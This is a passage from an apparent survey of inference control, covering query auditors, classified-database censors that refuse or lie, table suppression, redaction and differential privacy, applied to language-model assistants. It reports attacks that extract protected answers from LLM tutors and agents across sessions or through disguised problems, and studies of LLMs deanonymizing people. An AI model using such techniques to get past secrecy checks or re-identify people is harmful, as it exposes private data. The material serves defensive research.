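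For yes/no data, a simulatable auditor that guards against every possibility is absurdly strict. It must deny the first count, because any count might equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in it has the disease. This holds even if the count covers 10,000 patients and nobody seriously expects them all to be ill.

Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed a probabilistic definition of compromise. The auditor starts with an assumption about how likely each value is. An answer compromises a patient if it changes the probability that the patient's value lies in some small range by more than a permitted factor. The auditor estimates how often the next answer would compromise a patient across the data sets that fit the past answers, and denies the query if the risk is too high. It doesn't use the true answer, so its decision is still simulatable.

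Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, independently of one another, and the hospital will let an answer move any patient's probability to anywhere from 8% to 12%. In a group of 100, the number of patients with the disease falls outside 8 to 12 about 40% of the time, so the auditor denies a query for that count. In a group of 10,000, the count falls outside 800 to 1,200 less than one time in a billion, so the auditor answers.

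The new definition is stricter than the old one in one respect, because it counts a large shift in probability as a breach even if the exact value stays hidden. It is also more fragile, because it depends on the auditor's assumption about what the user believed beforehand. For example, a user who already knows 9,999 of the 10,000 diagnoses can subtract them from a total to get the last one.

Large databases also help under the older definition. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, found that an auditor of sums needs to deny few queries when the database is large. A likely reason is that n independent totals determine every value in a database of n patients, so the auditor can answer at most n − 1 totals that the user could not already calculate. With three patients the limit is two, and the user in the example had used both. With 100,000 patients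 it is 99,999, far more than most researchers will ever ask for. Once a user reaches the limit, the auditor has to deny every new total for as long as the data stays the same.

### Users who pool their answers

An auditor that keeps a separate log for each user fails against collusion, as the overlap rule does. If a colleague asks for x₁ + x₃, each log looks safe on its own. Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing could work in practice, largely for this reason, but they thought it too early to give up on the method.

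The hospital could put all its researchers' queries in one log and treat them as a single user. That stops the attack, but all the researchers share one limit of n − 1 totals. A researcher may get a denial because of what others asked last year, and anyone could make the database useless by using up the limit with pointless queries. The denials may also show one researcher what another has been studying, but they can't reveal a patient's value, because even the complete log would not reveal it.

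This common log has to exclude the answers doctors receive. Doctors see full records, so including those answers would make the auditor deny the researchers almost everything. The remaining risk is that a doctor could pass a diagnosis to a researcher, which no auditor could prevent.

### What a chatbot's auditor would need

A database provides several things an auditor needs with little extra work. The protected facts are the entries in a column, the rules of arithmetic determine what can be inferred from the answers, and every answer passes through one program that can log it. For a chatbot, someone would have to build each of these and also find a defence against collusion.

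A homework tutor is a manageable case because it has only one main secret, the solution to the exercise. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) built an auditor for such a tutor in *Leaks by Installments*. In one exercise, a bus travels at 54 km per hour for three hours and at 41 km per hour for two, and the fare is 7 cents per km. The auditor turns the solution into a graph of linked steps: 162 km, 82 km, 244 km in total, and a fare of 1,708 cents. A ledger for each student records which of these values the tutor has disclosed and which kinds of calculation it has demonstrated.

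Before the tutor sends a reply, the software works out what the student could derive from it. A step counts as derivable if the student has seen that kind of calculation and has, or can derive, the numbers it uses. If the reply would let the student derive the final answer, or more than half of the steps they have not yet done alone, the software sends a guiding question instead.

Muttineni and colleagues tested the ledger on two small language models with 60 exercises each. In one attack, the student asked for a single step per session. In another, the student asked for a full solution to a "practice" exercise that was the same problem with different numbers. The table shows how often the student got the answer.

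| Attack | Tutor model | No check | Check within each session | Ledger across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per session | Qwen2.5-3B | 43% | 6% | 6% |
| One step per session | Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| Same problem, new numbers | Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 58% | 8% |
| Same problem, new numbers | Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 100% | 18% |

Simulated honest students still finished 98% of the exercises. The long memory made no difference to the first attack, perhaps because the exercises had only four steps. The large gain against the second attack came from recognising the structure of a disguised problem, but the software matched only 82% of the renumbered exercises to the originals. In a simulation with a 98% match rate, 27% of attacks of the second kind still succeeded because each attacker had twelve attempts. Making the software stricter after each refusal lowered this to about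 11%.

This system has a list of protected facts, a model of what follows from them and a log that outlasts the session. However, its decisions are not simulatable, because the software compares the tutor's draft reply with the secret solution. Suppose the correct fare is 1,708 cents. If a student asks whether it is 1,708, a reply confirming the guess contains a protected value, so the software blocks it. If the student asks about 1,650 instead, a reply rejecting the guess may contain no protected value and get through. The student could then infer from a block that the guess was right. Muttineni and colleagues did not test this attack, but language models do seem vulnerable to requests for confirmation. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, about 26% of the turns that sought confirmation disclosed the protected value, compared with less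 than 3% for any other type of turn.

### What follows from a taxi

The hospital's assistant would need something much larger than a graph of four sums. If it suggests a taxi for Mrs Lindqvist, the receptionist could infer that she has epilepsy, a broken ankle or an appointment that involves sedation. How confident that inference can be depends on medical knowledge, the appointment book and what the receptionist knows about her.

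One approach is to let language models judge what an adversary could infer. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested this with several agents, each holding harmless pieces of a fact that was sensitive as a whole. When each agent reasoned alone about what the questioner might be after, leakage fell, but the agents became noticeably less useful for ordinary requests. Agents that consulted one another before replying balanced secrecy and usefulness better, because consulting gave them some of the information a shared log would provide. But a model's judgment doesn't prove that an answer is safe, and its refusals may depend on the secret.

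Other systems count how much they disclose without modelling what it implies. *PlanTwin* (2026), a design for agents that plan with the help of a cloud service, gives each field of a record a weight based on how much it helps identify the person or object. The software adds up the weights of the fields disclosed so far in the conversation and blocks the next one if it would push the total over a limit. This is easy to run and explain, and *PlanTwin* does not claim to offer a full guarantee. However, adding the weights misses how much more fields can reveal in combination. For example, hundreds of people may have a rare occupation and hundreds may live in a small village, but only one person in that village may have that occupation.

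*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) comes closer to a formal limit. Its ledger measures how strongly private text influences an answer, in units of information called nats. A secret code with a million possible values contains about 13.8 nats. With no budget limiting this influence, the system disclosed the code in 46 of 48 trials. With one of its methods for enforcing a budget, it never disclosed the code at 4 or 16 nats. The theory still allows a disclosure rate of up to 34% at 4 nats. It sets no limit at 16 nats, because the budget is larger than the secret, so the lack of disclosures there is only a test result. The budget also applies to each answer separately. If the amounts add up, four answers at 4 nats each total 16 nats, and the guarantee no longer holds.

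*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) bounds how much more confident an attacker can become in a forbidden conclusion over k interactions. Its result for combining the interactions is non-adaptive: it assumes the attacker fixes the questions in advance, so it doesn't cover a chatbot user who chooses each question after reading the last reply.

### One log for many accounts

A complete log matters even when each answer looks safe. Liu and colleagues, whose SafeNLIDB model decides which database questions to answer, use a request for a list of students' disabilities without names as an example of a risk-free query. They consider it safe because the user doesn't know the order of the rows. But if the user may also ask for a list of names, and the database returns it in the same order, the two lists together show who has which disability. To notice this, an auditor would have to see both requests,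 even if they arrive in different sessions or through different tools.

The queries may also come from different people. Muttineni and colleagues acknowledge that a student with several accounts can get around their ledger. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, calculated what such accounts gain in systems that retrieve documents for a language model. The systems in the paper add random noise when they choose documents, which gives each account a differential privacy guarantee. A number, epsilon, limits how much one document can change the probability of anything the account receives. If k accounts pool their results, the group's epsilon grows roughly with the square root of k.

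With an epsilon of 1, one document can change a probability by a factor of about 2.7, ignoring a small allowance for rare failures. Colluding accounts can together exceed that factor while each stays within its own limit. Ten accounts have a joint epsilon of about 3.16, which gives a factor of about 24. Fifty have a joint epsilon of about 7.07, which gives a factor of nearly 1,200.

Burnat proposes an audit that certifies the guarantee for groups up to a declared size. It is the only one of these designs that quantifies collusion, but its figure is valid only if the operator has not underestimated the group's size, and the estimate may miss accounts that deliberately vary their behaviour. The guarantee covers which documents the system retrieves, but not what the model writes about them. The budgets also reset each audit period, so an attacker with one account can collect over ten periods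 what ten accounts could collect in one.

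## Refusing, lying and cover stories in classified databases

Classified databases are the closest precedent for a shared language model because they release individual records to anyone with the right clearance, whereas statistical databases release only totals. Each item in these "multilevel" databases has a classification label, and users with different clearances get different answers from the same system. In the 1990s, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues surveyed the research on these systems for the US National Computer Security Center in *NCSC Technical Report*. They found many partial defences against inference but concluded that a general solution is not possible.

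### A secret destination and an unclassified phone book

Suppose a database of military flights hides one flight's destination from the ground crew but shows them its cargo and fuel, because they have to load both. The aircraft takes on 35 tonnes of fuel, including a five-tonne reserve. It burns five tonnes an hour and cruises at 800 km an hour, so it is probably going about 4,800 km. The cargo is spare parts for a radar that the air force uses at three bases, and only one of them is that far away. The crew can therefore work out the destination from data they were allowed to read.

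This is the inference problem. A tracker needs overlapping queries, but this attack needs only some knowledge of aircraft and radars. Its conclusion is not certain, since the plane might be carrying extra fuel for the return trip. Researchers at SRI International, a research institute, therefore distinguished between strict deductions, conclusions that need a plausible extra assumption, and evidence that only raises the probability of a secret to an unacceptable level. Many designers considered only inferences based entirely on facts stored in the database, but Ashby and colleagues point out that a real adversary also uses common sense and specialist knowledge.

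Aggregation is a related problem, in which items that are harmless individually become secret when combined. Sometimes the secret is the link between two kinds of data. For example, a list of employees and a list of salaries may each be unclassified, while what each person earns is sensitive. A database can handle this fairly well by storing the two lists separately and giving the link between them a higher classification label.

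A secret is much harder to protect when it lies in the quantity of data. The standard example is an intelligence agency's phone book, in which every entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. It is hard to say how many entries make the book secret, or even what the secret is. It may be the size of the agency or the staffing of one office. A list of army units poses the same problem, because counting the combat units reveals the army's fighting strength, and counting the communications units might reveal it too. Agencies accept these awkward rules because ordinary work would be impossible if every phone number were secret. Some researchers considered the rules unsound from the start.

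### Relabelling the data

The obvious remedy is to correct the labels when designing the database. Ashby and colleagues say an item's label should be at least as restrictive as the labels of all the data that affect it. The destination affects how much fuel the plane needs, so the fuel figure should be secret too. That blocks the inference, but everyone who fuels the plane then needs a secret clearance.

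Design tools could find some of these problems automatically. SRI's prototype, DISSECT, searched for secret links between two tables that a user could also reconstruct through a chain of less secret links. It could then raise labels along the chain, taking into account how much the designer wanted to avoid each change. But it used little outside information, so it could not be expected to detect what a radar part suggests about a destination.

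Another test, by a researcher named Marks, doesn't require a list of what the attacker knows. If two flights have the same cargo and fuel but different destinations, an attacker can't deduce the destination from cargo and fuel, whatever else they know about aircraft. If all flights with the same cargo and fuel go to the same place, such a deduction may be possible, so the data fail the test. The test is cautious, because the match may be a coincidence. In a small table, where hardly any two flights have the same cargo and fuel, nearly everything would fail. Data that pass may still let an attacker make a good guess at the destination.

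Raising labels can't hide data that are already public, or data that the law requires to be released. It can also open a new route to the secret. For example, if the database hides the fuel figure only for flights with secret destinations, a missing figure reveals that the destination is secret. Finding labels that close the known routes while withholding as little data as possible can be NP-complete, so no fast and exact method is known. Chen (2005), in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, found that design-time methods often over-classify data. Checking at query time keeps more data available but takes much more computing.

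### Checking each query as it arrives

MITRE, where Bell and LaPadula had worked, built a prototype of such a run-time check. A program called a constraint processor sat between the user and the database. It held a set of security rules, a record of what the user had already retrieved and some knowledge about the outside world. It could use these to rewrite a query before the database ran it, or to remove items from the result. In the flight example, a rule might be that cargo and fuel together reveal the destination. A crew member could retrieve the secret flight's cargo, but a later query for fuel would come back without that flight.

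This lets users see more than making the fuel figure secret for everyone would, since it withholds only the second half of a dangerous pair. But somebody has to write the rule, and if nobody has thought of the radar parts, the processor will release both halves. The processor also applies its rules while the user waits, so MITRE reduced the delay by moving some of them into a second program that labelled data as they entered the database.

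Deleting the history after a year also causes a problem, because a patient user can still remember what was in it. Ashby and colleagues acknowledge that collusion remains a threat too, since the fueller can ask about the fuel and the loader about the cargo.

### Two versions of one flight

A third remedy, called polyinstantiation, is to store different versions of a record for different levels. It began as a way to stop error messages from revealing secret records. Databases normally require every flight number to be unique, so if an uncleared clerk tries to enter flight 417 when a secret flight 417 already exists, an error message would reveal the secret flight. A multilevel database can avoid this by treating the classification label as part of the number, so that an unclassified 417 and a secret 417 can both exist.

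The same mechanism can store a cover story. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article from the early 1990s in a journal of the US National Security Agency, argues for using one. A curious user may start to investigate if the database leaves a flight's cargo blank, but has no reason to if it lists food instead of the weapons the plane actually carries. A cover story may also be true but vague. A user with a low clearance might read that a plane carries "equipment", while one with top secret clearance reads "electronic equipment".

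The article also gives an example of how a cover story can fail. An unclassified record describes a reconnaissance flight as a delivery of medical supplies to Europe, but other unclassified tables list the flight's pilot, the pilot's organisation and the type of mission that organisation flies. Anyone who follows these links can discover the flight's real purpose. The database's owner then needs either another cover story somewhere along the chain or a different set of tables.

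In the second example, the cover story causes the leak. An organisation's specialty, Russian, is confidential, so its unclassified record says only "Language". The record also has to be usable, so it includes the real phone number. A public phone book shows which employees have that number, and an education table shows that they studied Russian. To prevent this, the owner would have to invent a phone number too, but then nobody could call the organisation.

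The example also has a flaw that the article does not discuss. The sample guideline replaces only two specialties, Russian and metalinguistics, with "Language". Other specialties are unclassified unless stated otherwise, so a French unit would presumably be listed as French. A reader who knows the guideline can therefore infer that a unit labeled "Language" works on either Russian or metalinguistics. The label would hide the specialty better if every language unit had it.

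### Refusing, lying or both

Logicians asked what a system must do to make such leaks impossible. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet published an early answer in 1983, and Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti later developed what is now called controlled query evaluation. The database is a collection of statements that are true or false, and its owner supplies a list of secrets. A program called a censor keeps a log, K, of everything the user is assumed to know, including all the answers so far. For each yes/no question, the censor computes what the user could deduce from K and the answer.

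Biskup (2016), in *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution*, sets out the rules for three kinds of censor:

- A censor that only refuses gives the correct answer if K already implies it. Otherwise it considers both "yes" and "no", and refuses if either of them, added to K, would imply a secret.
- A censor that only lies does so if the correct answer, added to K, would imply that at least one of the secrets is true.
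- A combined censor first checks whether the correct answer, added to K, would imply a secret. If so, it checks the opposite answer, gives that as a lie if it is safe, and refuses if it is not.

Suppose there are two secrets about a flight, that it carries weapons and that it carries an agent. In fact it carries weapons and no agent. A clerk who knows nothing about the flight asks three questions in this order:

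| Question | Truth | Refusing only | Lying only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there weapons or an agent on board? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Are there weapons? | Yes | Refused | No | Refused |
| Is there an agent? | No | Refused | No | Refused |

The lying censor answers the first question falsely, although the truth would not reveal which of the two is on board. If it answered "yes" and then denied the weapons, the clerk would conclude with certainty that there was an agent, which is false but still on the list of secrets. If the clerk then asked about the agent, "yes" would state a secret and "no" would contradict the earlier answers and expose the lie. Biskup and Weibert (2005), in *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, call this a "hopeless situation". A censor that can only lie has to avoid it by protecting the statement "weapons or an agent" from the beginning.

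This makes lying useless for some secrets. Suppose the list contains every possible destination of a flight as a separate secret. The user already knows that the plane is going to one of them, so the censor cannot protect the statement that at least one of the secrets is true.

Refusing has a different drawback. Suppose a second flight carries neither weapons nor an agent, and a clerk asks only about weapons. The true answer, "no", would do no harm. But if the censor refused only when there were weapons, the clerk could infer "yes" from any refusal. The censor therefore has to refuse for the harmless flight too, for the same reason that an auditor's denials have to be simulatable.

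The combined censor would truthfully tell this clerk "no", and it also answered the first question in the table truthfully, so it avoids a needless refusal in one case and a needless lie in the other. But the gain is smaller than it looks, because if the first question is about weapons, this censor says "no" for every flight, armed or not. A clerk who knows the rules therefore learns no more from the "no" than from a refusal, so the lie helps the owner mainly with clerks who don't know that the system lies.

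### What the proof covers

Biskup states a theorem that holds for all three censors. For any database, secrets and questions, each secret is false in some possible database that fits what the user knew at the start and would have produced the same answers. The user can therefore never be certain that a secret is true, even after studying how the censor works. The theorem requires that the user's initial knowledge not already give the protected statements away, and the list of destinations breaks this condition.

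The guarantee is weaker than noninterference, which requires that the answers not depend on the protected data at all. This guarantee only requires that the answers fit at least one possible database in which the secret is false, however unlikely that database is. In the table, the refusing censor confirmed that the flight carried weapons or an agent. If agents almost never fly, the clerk can be nearly sure that it carried weapons, and the theorem still holds. The owner can prevent this by adding "weapons or an agent" to the list of secrets, but has to anticipate the problem.

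The censor must also know what the user knows. If the user knows that this type of plane never carries passengers but the log doesn't include that fact, the same "yes" reveals the weapons. Keeping separate logs for two users can also let them discover that the system lies by comparing answers. The combined censor might tell one clerk that there are weapons or an agent on board, and tell another, who asks about each separately, that there are neither.

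Real databases also have gaps, and a truthful "unknown" can leak information. Suppose a database might have no record of whether a flight carries weapons. One of the refusing censors in Biskup and Weibert refuses to answer if the flight carries weapons or if the record is missing, and truthfully says "no" if there are no weapons. It can now give that harmless "no" because a refusal could simply mean that the record is missing, but it can no longer answer "unknown".

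The censor also has to solve a logic problem for each question, which can be slow even for restricted languages. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) proved that answering some common kinds of query under such protection is coNP-complete, as is auditing yes/no data. It also showed that an efficient method exists for a class of secrecy rules with no circular dependencies.

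### A censor for a language model

A language model's refusals, like a database's, should not depend on what the record contains. If a hospital assistant refuses to discuss epilepsy only when the patient has it, the refusal reveals the diagnosis.

The rest is much harder to transfer to a language model. A censor has a list of secrets, a log in a formal language and a theorem prover that can find everything the log implies. A language model may be able to infer what a taxi suggests about a patient, or what radar parts suggest about a flight, but it has no complete list of such consequences that a program could check a reply against.

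Tests of language models tend to use a narrower idea of a secret. *Doc-PP* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, pairs each forbidden topic with a particular value in the document. It tests models with direct questions about the topic, and then with requests for summaries in which a helpful answer might include the value. This usefully tests whether a model follows its instructions, but a censor would also have to withhold other facts from which the user could calculate the value.

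Models do not yet apply even simple rules consistently. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tested whether AI agents passed on four protected values, including a person's age and income bracket, when they used outside tools. With no visible rule, the agents leaked in 20 of 30 sessions. With a rule that prohibited sharing particular fields, they leaked in 14 of 30, and with one that explained which purposes took priority, in 8 of 30. Under that last rule, two DeepSeek models never leaked, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in two thirds of its sessions, the same share as with no rule. Each model's figure comes from only six sessions, so the ranking could easily change, but a correctly programmed censor would have applied the rule in every session.

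A more promising use of the old work is to have a model prepare the rules and a database enforce them. *PIMENTO* (2026) makes text available for database queries and uses a language model to translate privacy rules into SQL. When a query arrives, the system fills in who is sending the data, who will receive it and for what purpose. If a physician is sharing records with a resident, for example, it releases data only for the patients whose records the rules allow the physician to share. The SQL provably permits exactly what the rules permit, provided that the model translated them faithfully. A person can check the translation before any user asks a question, which is not possible with a refusal that the model improvises during a conversation. The released data can still imply facts that the rules don't cover.

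### The case for and against cover stories

A user who is refused an answer can infer that there may be something to find. In the hospital, "I can't discuss that patient's condition" could start a rumour, while a bland answer would not. This is the best argument for letting an assistant use cover stories. It may be decisive in some intelligence work, where the existence of a secret can be as sensitive as its content.

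But less-cleared users act on what they read. A loader who believes that a crate of ammunition contains food will store it in the wrong place. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, prefer refusals in hospitals and military applications for this reason. Doctors and nurses, for example, need reliable information to choose the right medication. A user who is refused at least knows to ask a colleague.

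Lying is likely to damage users' trust in a language model more than their trust in a database. Models already make mistakes, and users can sometimes catch them by noticing that an answer doesn't fit the other facts. If staff learn that the assistant also lies to some of them on purpose, they can't tell whether an odd answer is an error to report or a cover story to leave alone. An improvised lie must also agree with every past and future answer the assistant gives to that user and to anyone the user talks to. The lying censor keeps its answers to one user consistent by using a complete log and a theorem prover, neither of which a chatbot normally has.

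Vague but true answers avoid much of this, as long as the assistant is equally vague about people with nothing to hide. If it tells the receptionist that every patient should ask the doctor about driving, it protects Mrs Lindqvist without deceiving anyone, though patients with a sprained wrist will ask a needless question.

An organisation can also write its cover stories itself and store them in the records that less-cleared users see. An assistant that can read only those records will repeat the story and has no other version to reveal. But it may still help a user discover that the story is false. If a user asks whether a flight is really delivering medical supplies, an assistant with access to the other unclassified tables could follow the chain of records from the pilot to the mission in seconds.

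## Suppressed cells and added noise in published statistics

A statistical agency that publishes a table also has to choose between refusing to answer and giving an inaccurate answer. It can leave a cell blank, or change the numbers slightly and tell readers it has done so. Every reader gets the same table, so the agency doesn't need an auditor to keep a log of past answers. But before publishing, it has to find every combination of numbers that could reveal confidential information, because it can't take back a table that people have already copied.

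### Why one blank is not enough

The agency starts with primary suppression, which means blanking every cell that would reveal too much on its own. For counts of patients, that may be any cell below a minimum size. For economic totals, Denning and Schlorer describe a dominance rule that the US Census Bureau has used, under which a total is sensitive if n or fewer contributors account for more than k% of it. If a single firm makes 95% of a region's steel, the region's total is a good estimate of that firm's output, however many small firms also contribute.

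The row and column totals then undo the blank. Fischetti and Salazar (2001), in *Solving the Cell Suppression Problem on Tabular Data with Linear Constraints*, use a table of business investment, in millions of guilders. The figure for Activity II in Region C is confidential, and the agency publishes this:

| | Region A | Region B | Region C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity I | 20 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
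| Activity II | hidden | 19 | hidden | 49 |
| Activity III | hidden | 32 | hidden | 61 |
| Total | 45 | 101 | 44 | 190 |

The confidential figure is 22. If the agency had hidden only that cell, a reader could have calculated it from the row (49 − 8 − 19) or the column (44 − 10 − 12). So the agency has to hide a second cell in the row and another in the column. But each of those would be the only blank in its own column or row, so a reader could recover them and then the first cell. Hiding a fourth cell, where that column and row cross, prevents this. Statisticians call the three extra blanks complementary suppressions.

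The agency tests whether the blanks are enough by subtracting the published cells from the totals, as a reader would. The hidden cells add up to 30 in the second row, 29 in the third row, 25 in Region A and 34 in Region C. If the confidential figure is x, the other three must be 30 − x, 34 − x and x − 5. Investment can't be negative here, so x lies between 5 and 30. For larger tables, a computer uses a standard method called linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each sensitive cell that fit all the totals. If a range is too narrow, the agency hides more cells.

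The range of 5 to 30 assumes a reader with no other knowledge. The confidential figure could be 5 only if Activity II's investment in Region A were 25, and it could be 30 only if that investment were 0. The investment is actually 8. Fischetti and Salazar calculate that the range shrinks to between 18 and 26 if a reader can rule out values more than 50% away from the true ones.

Small counts are harder to hide. Suppose a hospital's table has a two-by-two block of hidden counts. After a reader subtracts the published cells, the rows of the block add up to 3 and 27, and the columns to 28 and 2. If the first cell is a, the cell beside it is 3 − a, the cell below it is 28 − a, and the last one is a − 1. None of them can be negative, so there are only three possibilities:

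| First cell | Cell beside it | Cell below it | Last cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 2 |

If the first cell counts the HIV patients from one village, a reader can still infer from the four blanks that the village has at least one and at most three.

### Finding the cheapest blanks

Every extra blank withholds information from honest readers, so the agency wants as few as possible, or the set that loses the least information. This is easy with one sensitive cell in a ten-by-ten table, because the cell is a corner of 81 rectangles and the agency can test them all. With many sensitive cells, one extra blank can help protect several of them, so the best choice for one cell depends on the choices for the others. The agency can still test a proposed set of blanks fairly quickly, but the number of sets doubles with every cell it could hide. Finding the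 best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every table.

In practice, agencies can still do well. Fischetti and Salazar note that the usual formulation needs more than 10 million variables and 20 million constraints for a table of 100 by 100 cells with 5% of them sensitive. By reformulating the problem, they had already found optimal solutions for some two-way tables with 250,000 cells, and then extended the approach to tables with more dimensions and to sets of linked tables. Linked tables have to be protected together because protecting each one separately doesn't make the whole set safe.

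Suppression is poorly suited to an assistant that takes any question. Denning and Schlorer point out that suppressed cells come in blocks of 2^m when a table combines m attributes, which means four cells for two attributes and 1,024 for ten. The agency also has to redo the suppression whenever the data changes, which for a hospital is every day.

### What the rule gives away

Suppose the hospital in the two-by-two example publishes zeros and hides only positive counts. A reader who knows this can rule out the first and third possibilities, since each has a zero in a hidden cell. Only the second remains, so the reader knows all four counts.

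The hospital's test would have given a range of 1 to 3, because it treats every table with the right totals as possible, even tables for which the hospital would have hidden different cells. An auditor whose denials depend on the true answer makes the same mistake. Choosing the blanks to minimise the loss of information can also help an attacker. Agencies often measure that loss by the size of the hidden numbers, so an attacker who knows this can guess that the complementary cells are small.

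Denning and Schlorer say that agencies usually keep the n and k of the dominance rule secret. This makes the attack harder, but the protection then depends on nobody leaking or guessing the two numbers. A sounder test would include only tables for which the agency's own rule produces the same blanks, though this takes more computing.

### Redacted text has no totals

A hospital that blacks out a name in a doctor's note can't run the agency's test, because the note has no totals that limit what the blank could contain. What a reader can infer depends on the rest of the note and on what else the reader knows. Researchers therefore evaluate redaction methods by trying to recover the hidden text, which can show that a method fails but can't prove that it is safe.

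One kind of attack tries to restore the missing words. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, trained a small language model to fill in blanks using passages from other documents. The table shows how often the model restored the exact original words, depending on which documents it could search.

| Documents the attacker can search | Court rulings | Clinical notes | Wikipedia biographies |
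|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 18.3% | 6.3% |
| General background | 11.3% | 18.9% | 7.6% |
| Also the other documents, unredacted | 14.3% | 42.3% | 9.6% |
| Also the original of this document | 66.0% | 90.9% | 80.1% |

The last row mostly measures how well the software finds and copies the original. The third row is more relevant to a hospital. Access to other notes more than doubled the recovery rate for clinical notes, probably because most patients had several notes and one could fill the gaps in another. An assistant that redacts one document for a user but retrieves a related one in full would let the user fill the gaps in the same way. But the clinical notes were synthetic, and the model was very small by current standards.

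Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* that text removed by their own company's system was hard to reconstruct. But an attacker may still be able to work out who a document is about without recovering the removed text.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, gave an attacker three reworded facts about a patient, chosen at random from the patient's record. Software then searched for the best match among records from which a commercial tool had removed identifiers. The attacker could still infer 74% of the original information. The patient records came from medical exam questions, and much of the 74% was medical detail that the tool was never meant to remove. The tool's real failure was that a few facts a neighbour might know could lead to the right record.

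Language models have also made matching easier for people without special skills. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings from Netflix. They gave an agent two of one customer's ratings and asked it to find that customer among 1,000. The dates were shifted by up to three weeks, and about half the scores were off by a star. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time with only plain-language instructions, compared with 56% to 60% for a method experts designed for the purpose. Claude 4.5 succeeded only 53% of the time, but both models succeeded more than 90% of the time when given four or more ratings.

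Tests on real interviews are difficult to score because the researchers don't know who took part. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an agent claimed to identify 11 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, but two of the transcripts contradicted the match in some respects. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by having a language model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They removed the direct identifiers and asked 15 configurations of language models to name each person. The best five were right 47% to 48% of the time. Three models with downloadable weights named 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

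Wen and Li then tested further redaction on 143 of the interviews, chosen because at least one model had identified the person. Standard software that masks names of people, places and organisations lowered the average success rate from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. The software changed less than half a percent of the text, and a job, a project and a span of years can together identify someone without a name. Replacing such details with false ones worked better, lowering the average to 34%, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. The interviewees all had a public online presence, so the rates would probably be lower for most hospital patients.

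Removing more text also removes more of what readers need. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from 514 emails and essays, and marks which ones various secrecy policies would forbid. Masking words removed 36% to 52% of the forbidden facts. The most thorough method, two rounds of rewriting by GPT-5-mini, removed 81% of them but kept only 38% of the harmless facts. An older model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged what a reader could still infer, so a stronger reader might recover more.

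### How much noise is enough

The other option is to make the answers slightly wrong by adding noise. If the software draws fresh noise for every answer, a user can ask the same question 100 times and average the results, which makes the typical error ten times smaller. Denning and Schlorer recommend giving equivalent queries the same noisy answer, although the software then has to recognise equivalent queries that are worded differently.

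In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that noise can fail to protect privacy even if no question is repeated. For example, a hospital might have n patients, each of whom either has a disease or does not. A user may ask how many patients in any group have it, and the hospital's answer is off by at most E. A user with an answer for every possible group could then look for any list of n diagnoses that fits all the answers to within E.

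The user's list is wrong about at most 4E patients. Let G be the patients who have the disease but whom the list marks as healthy. The true number of ill patients in G is the size of G, while the number according to the list is zero. The hospital's answer for G is within E of both numbers, so G has at most 2E members. By the same argument, the list marks at most 2E healthy patients as ill. With 10,000 patients and errors of up to 100, the user gets at least 96% of the diagnoses right.

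Dinur and Nissim also proved a version that needs far fewer queries than the impossible 2^10,000. If the errors are well below √n, an attacker can recover nearly all the diagnoses with a number of queries that grows only as a fixed power of n. For 10,000 patients, √n is 100. Counts with that much noise can still be useful for research, because chance alone gives a count from a sample of 10,000 a standard deviation of up to 50. But the noise would swamp a count of 30 patients with a rare disease.

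### The 2010 census

A reconstruction attack uses published statistics to work out the records behind them. Suppose three people live on a street. One table lists their median age as 30 and their mean age as 44. Another shows that two of them are women, with a mean age of 24. The three ages add up to 132 and the women's ages to 48, so the man is 84. The median of three ages is the middle one, so one woman is 30 and the other is 18. Together, the tables reveal everyone's age and sex, even though they contain only summary statistics.

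Researchers at the US Census Bureau reconstructed individual records from the Bureau's own published 2010 tables, then matched them to a file with names. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) reports their claim that an attacker with an accurate file could re-identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population.

Muralidhar disputes this, arguing that the tables fit a practically infinite number of reconstructions, each of which would attach different identities to the records, so matching one of them proves little. The objection is fair where several reconstructions are possible, but it doesn't apply where the tables allow only one, as on the street with three people. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* that an attacker could verify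 from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect in 70% of census blocks, home to 97 million people. For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It is a property of the procedure that produces the answers, so it doesn't depend on guessing which attack a user will try. Let M be a randomised procedure, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

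Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

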